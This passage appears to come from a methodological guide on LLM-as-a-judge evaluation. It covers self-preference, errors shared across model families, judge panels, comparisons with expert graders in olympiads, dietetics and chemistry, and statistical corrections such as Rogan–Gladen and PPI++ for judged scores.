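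The medical study has no independent ground truth yet, because the physicians' review is unfinished. It compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer, which rules out the explanation that a judge favors its own answers just because they are better. But if a judge correctly ranks its own answer higher for a strength that the other seven judges miss, the measure still counts this as bias. The LiveCodeBench results are stronger evidence that self-preference leads to errors, while the medical results show that it remains common among recent models.

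### Shared errors between model families

Choosing a judge from a different family than the candidates prevents direct self-preference, but models from different developers also make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour candidates that make mistakes similar to their own. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions with the kappa formula, but defined chance agreement as the agreement expected between two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For example, if two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually choose the same option on 80% of questions, their similarity is 0.42.

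Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions, without reference answers. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy could explain part of this, because better models are also more similar to a good judge, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

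A judge without a reference answer tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. When a question has a single answer, giving the judge a correct reference is probably the best protection against these shared errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The judges they used are now old, and they did not establish a cause for the correlation, but newer results are consistent with this finding.

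### What panels of judges achieve

A panel of several judges grades each answer by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different model families. The self-preference ratio for GPT-5's outputs fell from 20.15 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.18 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the panel was at least as accurate as its individual members, but none of the reductions in self-preference was statistically significant.

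A panel averages out errors that its members make separately. It can't average out those they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If r is 0.39, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. However many judges with this correlation a tester adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

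The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven model families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The reference for each item was the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the calculation with newer models on pairs of answers with known labels, and *SynthAVE* (2026) repeated it for 21 combinations of model and prompt that labelled product data.

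| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading judges were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing judges from different developers barely helped, since errors correlated at 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from another family helped more than adding another prompt.

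Having more effective votes doesn't always make a panel more accurate. Adding weaker open models made the votes more independent, but on the general benchmark RewardBench the mixed panel was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%. Kohli's panel matched its best member on one dataset and did 2.5 to 6.5 points worse on two others, while the panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge. A panel can still be a sensible choice for a tester who has no calibration set and so doesn't know which judge is best.

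For most scientific tests, two or three accurate judges from different model families, all unrelated to the candidates, should give most of the benefit of a panel. The tester should compare the panel with its best member on answers already known to be right or wrong. Unanimous verdicts also need checking, because when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time.

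## Comparing the judge with expert graders

Bias tests can show that a judge favours long answers or its own, but they don't measure how often it grades ordinary answers correctly. Measuring that requires experts to grade some of the same answers, so that the judge's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with one another. A judge that agrees with a chemist 75% of the time is doing well if two chemists agree 76% of the time, and badly if they agree 95% of the time.

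### How to run the comparison

1. Sample answers from every subject, candidate model and score level.
2. Set part of the sample aside for the final measurement, and use the rest to adjust the judge's prompt.
3. Remove the models' names and the judge's verdicts, shuffle the answers, and give the experts the same question, reference and rubric as the judge.
4. Have at least two experts grade each answer independently and write a short reason for each deduction.
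5. Measure how far the experts agree with one another before they discuss anything.
6. Compare the judge with each expert on the part of the sample set aside in step 2.
7. Let the experts settle their differences, then compare the judge with the settled grades.

A random sample usually contains too few wrong answers to measure specificity precisely. If a candidate is right 90% of the time, 100 random answers include about ten wrong ones, and a specificity of 80% measured on ten answers has a standard error of 13 points. With 60 wrong answers, the standard error is about 5 points. Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, but the tester can find more of them by sampling a larger share of the answers that the judge failed. The tester must then weight each graded answer by the number of answers it represents. If the experts grade one in 20 of the answers that the judge passed and one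 in four of those it failed, the weights are 20 and 4.

Suppose a laboratory samples ten answers from each of six models in each of four subjects, 240 in all. Two experts agree on whether an answer passes in 204 cases, or 85%. The judge agrees with each expert in about 197 cases, or 82%, which is close to the experts' rate. In chemistry, the experts agree on 54 of 60 answers (90%), but the judge agrees with each expert on only 42 (70%). In the other three subjects, the experts agree with each other 83% of the time and the judge agrees with each expert 86% of the time. The laboratory can use the judge for those three subjects, but it should improve the chemistry rubrics or have experts grade chemistry.

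Expert grading is slow, so most testers have experts grade only a sample of answers. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had business experts grade six models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions. Grading all six answers to one question took about five hours, and the whole project took more than 4,000 hours. For 33 of the questions, the researchers also mixed in an answer written by an expert, without telling the graders. The graders counted 92% of these answers as successes, compared with 57% for the best model on the full set of questions. Adding a few answers of known quality is an easy way to check that graders can recognize good work.

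### Agreement on criteria, answers and models

A judge can agree with experts about a model and disagree with them about most of its answers. In this example, an expert and a judge grade four answers from one model out of 10 points, with a pass threshold of 7:

| Answer | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 26 | 26 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 50% |

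The judge's total and pass rate match the expert's, but its scores differ from the expert's by 2 points on average, and it gives a different verdict on two of the four answers. The two may also disagree about answer 3, even though they gave it the same score. If the rubric has ten one-point criteria, the expert might credit the first six and the judge the third through eighth, in which case they would agree on only six of the ten.

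Someone choosing between models mainly needs the judge to agree with experts on each model's average score. Filtering out bad answers requires agreement on each answer, and finding out what a model gets wrong requires agreement on each criterion. If a paper reports agreement at only one of these levels, readers may not be able to tell whether the judge suits their purpose.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had ten models plan simulated experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms explained a catalytic reaction. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored each of several steps in the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2, including the design of an experiment that would distinguish the competing mechanisms. On that step, the two judges' average scores for the ten models had a rank correlation of 0.98, but their scores for 400 individual answers had a correlation of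 only 0.55.

Ranking the models correctly doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. In the business study, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but it gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the weakest 2.72 where they gave 3.04. It therefore overstated the gap between these two models by about two-thirds.

### Olympiad medalists as graders

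One of the closest matches between judges' and experts' grades in science comes from school olympiads, which publish official solutions and marking schemes. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 13 competitions in physics, chemistry and biology. To check their judges, they had olympiad gold medalists grade five models' answers to the theory exams of the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same answers. For every model and exam, each judge's total was within one point of the medalists' total, out of 30 in physics and 60 in chemistry.

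For each part of a question, the judges received the official answer, a detailed solution, the marking scheme and the maximum score. They had to give a score and evidence for each item, and a program checked the results for impossible scores. Zhao and colleagues achieved this level of agreement only after they included the experts' reasons for their grades and added rules for known edge cases, such as chemistry answers that look similar and question parts worth very few points.

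Some of these rules came from the medalists' comments. In chemistry, the medalists often gave no points to an answer that used the right terms but didn't specify a unique molecule, so the judge's instructions forbid it to fill in missing structures. The instructions also allow credit for steps after an error only if the candidate committed to a definite intermediate result. Comments like these make the written reasons in step 4 worth the extra time.

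The comparison has several weaknesses. Two medalists graded each exam jointly, so nobody knows whether one point is smaller or larger than the usual difference between two medalists grading separately. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the judges on the same answers they used to measure agreement, and describe no test on new answers. In some of the chemistry files, the experts commented on the automatic score as well as the answer, so they may have seen that score before settling on their own.

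The totals agree partly because errors on individual question parts cancel. In physics, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for individual parts differed from the medalists' by 0.066 points on average. With 40 parts per exam, these differences add up to about 2.6 points, but the totals differ by no more than 1, so more than half of the error must have cancelled. Its scores for individual parts still correlated with the medalists' at 0.83 in physics and 0.91 in chemistry. Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as well in physics, but its average error in chemistry was 14% of the available points, compared with 7.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

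Much of both judges' success probably comes from the parts that are easy to check. Zhao and colleagues also tested four judges on 50 chemistry answers that depended on molecular structure. The judges gave at least half a point too much on 5, 8, 9 and 21 of the answers, respectively. Results on a test with mostly structure questions are likely to be closer to these than to the agreement on total scores.

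The benchmark then uses Gemini judges to grade 14 newer models, and the top three are all from the Gemini family. Only one of the five models in the expert comparison was a Gemini, so that comparison can't rule out self-preference. A separate test gives some reassurance, because Gemini 3.5 Flash scored its own answers to the 2026 olympiads higher than two other judges did in physics but lower in chemistry. It gave them 29.8 points in physics and 56.0 in chemistry, compared with 29.1 and 56.7 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 28.3 and 57.1 from GPT-5.5.

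### Dietitians and psychologists

An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found much weaker agreement in two fields without official solutions. It recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, to each of 25 requests in its field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, first with a plain prompt and then with an instruction to act as an expert.

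| Field | Experts and judge, plain prompt | Experts and judge, expert prompt | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Mental health | 60% | 64% | 72% |

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If each answer is equally likely to win, chance-corrected agreement between the experts and the plain judge is 0.28 in dietetics and 0.20 in mental health, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 among the experts. The expert prompt has not been shown to close this gap. A four-point gain means one more agreement in every 25 requests, and the prompt lowered agreement on which mental health answer was clearer from 70% to 40%.

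The written explanations show why the judge and the experts disagreed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a few nonspecific symptoms. GPT-4 tended to overlook inaccurate or harmful advice of this kind. It also rated more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred short ones that a client could take in.

These figures come from a judge that is now several generations old and had no reference answer or rubric. Newer judges do well on some medical tasks, such as checking unaltered medical concepts in the healthcare review described earlier, but that task is much narrower than deciding which advice would help a client. Anyone grading advice in these fields should therefore run a new comparison rather than rely on the 2024 percentages or assume that better models have closed the gap.

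### Experiment plans, research reports and scientific laws

Results from 2026 vary with what the judge has to decide. In the study of catalytic reactions, two researchers with chemistry expertise independently graded 60 of the answers, six from each model. They didn't know which model had written an answer or how the judges had scored it. Kuroki and colleagues compared the researchers' grades with the average of the two judges' scores. The table shows rank correlations for two reasoning steps: designing an experiment that distinguishes the mechanisms, and predicting what each mechanism would produce.

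| Step and level | Experts with each other | Judges and first expert | Judges and second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, model averages | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Design, single answers | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Prediction, model averages | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Prediction, single answers | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The judges grade predictions about as well as the experts do, but it is less certain that they grade design as well. On model averages, the judges seem to agree with the experts at least as closely as the experts agree with each other, but ten models are too few to establish this. The correlation between judges and experts is 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.88, and the interval for the experts' correlation with each other, 0.60, is even wider. On single answers, where the sample is larger, the experts agreed with each other more closely than with the judges.

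In addition, none of the sampled answers from models that weren't judges got a zero for design from both judges. Both judges gave the top score to 21 of these answers, and each expert gave those 21 an average of 1.95 out of 2. The comparison therefore shows that the experts accept designs the judges consider good, but not whether the judges recognize bad ones. Sampling by score level would have helped to prevent this gap.

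A judge's agreement with experts may not hold when the tested models get different instructions. Kuroki and colleagues later told nine models to work through the reasoning steps explicitly. The judges' scores for prediction rose for all nine, but the models' accuracy at identifying the right mechanism didn't clearly improve. The changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 points, each small enough to be due to chance. The experts had graded only answers written under the original instructions, so their grades can't show whether the higher scores reflected better predictions.

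Experts agree much less about the overall quality of research. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss et al., 2026), AI systems ran small machine-learning studies and wrote reports on them. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair of reports, with five people per pair. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Its choice also matched the majority's on 8 of the 10 pairs.

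These results give limited support for the judge. The experts' 58% is only 8 points above the 50% expected from random choices, so their judgments are a weak standard. The confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and random choices would match the expert majority on at least 8 of 10 pairs about 5% of the time. The study gives some evidence that GPT-5.5 can predict which report most experts will prefer, but not that the preferred report contains better science.

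Agreement is much higher when the criteria are narrow. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compares its judges with the majority view of five experts on 135 items for each of three tasks. Kappa was 0.82 for deciding whether a proposed law met scientific requirements and 0.77 for deciding whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. The first task includes questions such as whether a formula ever gives a negative value for a quantity that can't be negative. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, can run the formula to check, which probably explains much of why agreement is higher than for the research reports.

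### When the experts disagree

In the study of scientific laws, the judges' kappas all fall within the range that pairs of experts reached with each other. This comparison favours the judges, because they were compared with a majority of five people, while each expert was compared with one other person. A majority makes fewer mistakes than its members, so the kappas don't show that the judges are as good as an expert.

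If five experts each grade 85% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently, two of them will agree 74.5% of the time. The majority will be right 97% of the time, so a judge that is also 85% accurate will agree with it 83% of the time. The judge appears to beat the experts by more than eight points even though it is only as accurate as each of them. A fairer test compares the judge with each expert individually, as Artiles and colleagues did. Another option is to leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the majority of the rest.

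Disagreement among experts also limits how often any judge can agree with them. If four experts prefer one report and the fifth prefers the other, a judge can agree with at most 80% of them, while only six of the ten pairs of experts (60%) agree with each other. A judge that always sides with the majority will therefore agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other, whether or not the majority is right.

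The correct grade depends on why the experts disagree. If some of them missed a sign error, they should settle the grade by discussion instead of a vote, because an expert who found the error is right even if four others missed it. If they read the rubric differently, the tester should reword the criterion and have them grade the answer again. If the question has more than one defensible answer, like the metal-fatigue problem in which two cutoffs are equally standard, the tester should accept all of them or remove the question from the score.

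When experts disagree on a judgment such as which research plan is more promising, there may be no fact that could settle it. The tester can then record the split instead of forcing a verdict, for example by scoring an answer 0.6 if three of five experts would accept it. The report should describe the result as a measure of expert opinion. Where an independent outcome exists, such as whether the experiment identified the right mechanism, it is a better standard than a vote.

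Experts agree more when the grading criteria are more specific. Arnal and colleagues had two experts grade each answer to a business question on five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication, and also on a checklist written for that question. The correlation between the two experts' scores was 0.29 for the general qualities and 0.52 for the checklist. Even with the checklist, the experts agreed too little for one expert's grades to be a good standard for evaluating the judge.

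Testers often want to recheck the answers on which the judge and the experts disagree, because the experts may be wrong. Rechecking only those answers can raise the measured agreement but never lower it. Suppose the judge and the experts agree on 180 of 200 answers, and rechecking the other 20 shows that the judge was right on 8. Agreement rises from 90% to 94%. Some of the 180 shared verdicts are probably wrong too, but nobody has rechecked them. The tester should therefore also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

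### Comparisons without published results

A benchmark paper may provide strong evidence that its questions are good but almost none that its judge grades accurately. For LifeSciBench, 453 outside experts reviewed the tasks, and more than 96% of them agreed that the tasks were realistic, scientifically grounded and useful for testing models. Their ratings support the choice of questions but don't measure how accurately the judge grades answers.

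For the spot check, Liu and colleagues had independent experts score a subset of the answers with the same rubrics. The paper lists the measures they used: correlation between scores, average error, agreement on passes and failures, and patterns of disagreement. But neither the main text nor the appendices gives results for any of these measures or the number of answers the experts graded. Agreement on passes and failures is the most important missing figure, because the benchmark's pass rates depend on verdicts near the 70% threshold.

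## Correcting and reporting a judged score

When experts have graded some of the same answers as the judge, the tester knows roughly how often the judge is wrong and can correct the judge's score for the remaining answers. The formula is simple, but the corrected score is often much less certain than the raw score seemed. Correction can even make a comparison between two models worse if the judge makes more mistakes grading one model's answers.

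### Correcting the raw score

Suppose a candidate answers 1,000 questions, half of them correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge accepts 450 of the 500 correct answers and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, so the raw score is 60%, ten points too high. In the earlier formula for a judged score, p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ), p is the expected raw score and θ the true accuracy. Solving for θ gives the correction:

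θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

The same judge can flatter a weak candidate and underrate a strong one:

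| True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | Correct answers rejected, per 100 answers | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 3 | 48% |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 60% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 84% |

The two kinds of mistakes cancel at a true accuracy of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 75% for this judge. The raw score is too high when true accuracy is below that point and too low when it is above.

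A scale with several grades needs a separate error rate for each way of confusing one grade with another. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and was biased toward the middle ones. It put about 312 papers in "weak accept", where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced the number to about 265. Six grades have 30 independent error rates, so the calibration set needs plenty of answers at every grade.

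### The confidence interval

The raw score, sensitivity and specificity are all estimates, and each adds uncertainty. Let n be the number of answers that only the judge grades, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration set. With q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the standard error of the corrected score is

√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

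The term with n reflects the limited number of test questions, since another 1,000 questions would give a slightly different raw score. The term with m₀ comes from measuring specificity on a limited number of wrong answers, and it matters most when the candidate is usually wrong. The term with m₁ comes from measuring sensitivity on a limited number of right answers, and it matters most when the candidate is usually right. Dividing by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) magnifies all three, so a poor judge gives a very wide interval.

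A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples. With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong ones, the interval for the candidate above runs from 39% to 60%. About half of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate. A tester who ignored the judge's errors would report 57% to 63%, which excludes the true value of 50%. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times with the same sample sizes, and their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At all but a few accuracies, the uncorrected interval almost never did.

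Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the term with n. Even with unlimited judged answers, the interval in the example would extend about 9 points on each side. It would narrow further only if experts graded more answers.

Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 expert-graded answers give an interval less than 10 points long. The raw score in their example is 30%, which the judge would give to a candidate that got everything wrong, so the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. With a raw score of 60%, the same judge needs about 640 expert-graded answers for an interval 10 points long, 5 on each side.

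Dividing the calibration set well helps a little. Lee and colleagues start with about ten correct and ten wrong answers to get rough error rates, then choose the rest so that

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

For 200 answers, this gives 107 wrong and 93 correct when the raw score is 60%, but 160 wrong and 40 correct when it is 30%.

### When expert grades alone are better

If the 200 calibration answers are a random sample of the candidate's own answers, the expert grades directly measure the candidate's accuracy. If the experts mark 100 of the 200 as correct, their grades alone give 50%, plus or minus 7 points. This is more precise than the corrected judge score, even though that score is based on 1,000 more answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the expert grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of the candidate's accuracy.

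Lee and colleagues compared the corrected score with human grades alone for seven judges, using Chatbot Arena votes. None of the judges was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's pass rate on a large set of answers by adding the experts' pass rate minus the judge's on a calibration set, which both have graded. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 5,000 answers. On a calibration set of 200 other answers, the experts pass 51% and the judge passes 62%. The corrected pass rate is 60% + (51% − 62%), or 49%.

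A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = expert pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and λ = 0 uses the expert grades alone. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts'. For the judge in the example it is about 0.6, which gives a score of 51% + 0.6 × (60% − 62%) = 49.8%. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero, so a bad judge does little harm to the estimate.

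The table shows how many expert-graded answers each method needs for an interval of ±5 points, assuming a true accuracy of 50%, a random calibration set and unlimited judged answers.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 384 | 384 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 640 | 90 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 292 | 77 |
| PPI++, best λ | 240 | 73 |

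Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The table also shows that improving the judge can save far more expert work than improving the formula.

The advantage depends on the calibration answers being typical of the ones to be scored. Suppose the calibration set comes from an older candidate that was right 80% of the time. The judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 gave that candidate 78%, so basic prediction-powered inference adds 2 points to every raw score. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 50% and a raw score of 60% then gets 62%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

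### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the candidate's accuracy and the judge's two error rates together. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, chooses the combination that makes the observed grades most probable, but limits the error rates to ranges based on the calibration set. For example, if the judge rejected 70 of 100 wrong answers, the method allows a specificity between about 64% and 75%.

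The ranges keep the estimate from drifting to implausible values when expert grades are scarce. They also introduce some bias, because the true rate can lie outside its range, which should happen fairly often with the default 75% intervals. Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, where it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more expert grades. A version that first groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. Their mathematical analysis covers fixed error rates rather than ranges estimated from the same data, and they didn't test scientific answers, so PPI++ is the safer default.

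Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether a candidate reaches a required accuracy. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a hypothesis test for this that accounts for the judge's estimated error rates and controls the risk of a wrong conclusion even in small samples.

### Comparing two models

Suppose two candidates each answer half of the questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from both, but its specificity is 0.7 for the first and 0.6 for the second, perhaps because the second belongs to the judge's own model family. The raw scores are 60% and 65%. If the tester measures the judge's error rates on the first candidate and applies them to both, the corrected scores are 50% and 58.3%, so the correction widens the gap from 5 points to 8.3 even though the candidates are equally accurate.

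Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error from borrowing another candidate's calibration set:

error = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Each difference is the judge's rate for the candidate being scored minus its rate for the candidate in the calibration set, and J comes from the calibration set. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.6, or 8.3 points. When J is low, even a small difference produces a large error.

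A judge's error rates can differ between candidates even if it isn't biased toward any of them. In the earlier rubric example with a pass threshold of 7 points, the judge's specificity would be 0.69 for a candidate whose failing answers all deserve 6.5 points and 0.98 for one whose failing answers all deserve 5. This makes sharing one calibration across candidates especially risky for rubric scores.

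*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with experts 95% of the time can still score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low. That level of agreement therefore guarantees the right order by itself only if the models' true scores differ by more than 10 points.

In the worst case, the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers as the key, and 80 of those answers are right. One candidate gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 15 more. The first matches the judge on 95 questions and the second on 85, so the better candidate scores lower because each judge error it avoids is marked wrong. By contrast, when Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was only 60% accurate but made its errors at random, the ranking of models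 on MMLU stayed almost perfect.

### When one calibration set can serve several models

Fiedler tested shared calibration by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The test used a third of the questions for calibration, and shared calibration used only Qwen's answers to them. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

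| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, shared calibration put Qwen 33 points ahead of Gemma when it was about 5 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ used the same number of known answers, divided between the two candidates, and correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

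These judges probably look worse than they are because their task was unusual. They saw the candidate's reasoning without its final letter and decided whether it was sound enough to reach the correct answer. A model can choose the right letter after poor reasoning, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been fair verdicts. The error formula applies whatever the reason for the difference.

One calibration set works for several models only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are nearly the same for all of them. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing a calibration set, but sharing can be unsafe even when the interval includes zero. In mathematics, the interval included zero, and the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen.

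Differences in sensitivity and specificity can also offset each other in J. On engineering questions, Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, but its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet shared calibration gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore better, but it requires some expert grades for every model, which reduces the saving from sharing a calibration.

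When the models answer the same questions, the interval for their difference should account for this. The bootstrap is a convenient method, which recalculates the result thousands of times on random resamples of the data. The tester should resample whole questions, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and resample the calibration set separately.

### The limit on grading stronger models

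Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much expert work any unbiased correction can save. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Each answer is right or wrong, and the judge gives one of these two verdicts.
- Experts grade a random sample of the candidate's answers, while the judge grades these and any number of others.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the grades and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
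- The judge agrees with the experts at least half of the time, but no more often than the candidate is right.

Under these conditions, adding the judge can at most double the value of the expert grades, so 100 expert grades plus a million judge verdicts are worth no more than 200 expert grades alone.

The proof starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate. Dorner and colleagues calculated this minimum with three unknowns, the candidate's accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It turned out to equal the variance of PPI++ with the best weight, so no unbiased method can do better. The judge therefore multiplies the value of the expert grades by at most

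1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' grades. The remaining step is to find the largest ρ² that the fourth condition allows. ρ² approaches this maximum when the judge rejects every wrong answer and agrees with the experts exactly as often as the candidate is right. If both rates are x, ρ² is (2x − 1)/(2x) and the multiplier is 2x, which is always less than 2.

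For example, suppose a candidate gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the experts on 90. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers, and its ten mistakes are correct answers that it also rejected. Only half of its 20 rejections are justified, and the tester needs expert grades to find that out. Combining 100 expert grades with the judge's grades then estimates the candidate's score as precisely as 180 expert grades alone. If the judge instead wrongly accepts five answers and wrongly rejects five, the combination is only as precise as about 125 expert grades.

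With a random calibration set and unlimited judged answers, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of an estimate from the expert grades alone. Under the theorem's conditions, ρ² is at most one half, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate's variance is at least as large.

The theorem depends on how often the judge agrees with experts, not on whether it can solve the problems, though people often summarize it as a limit on grading models stronger than the judge. With a reference answer, even a weak judge can agree with experts on almost every short answer, so the limit of two doesn't apply to a candidate that is right 60% of the time. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases, and the limit rises to eight if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the candidate. The original limit is most relevant to reference-free judging and hard research questions. It can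 also apply to short answers on a saturated test, where a candidate may be right more often than even a good matcher agrees with the experts.

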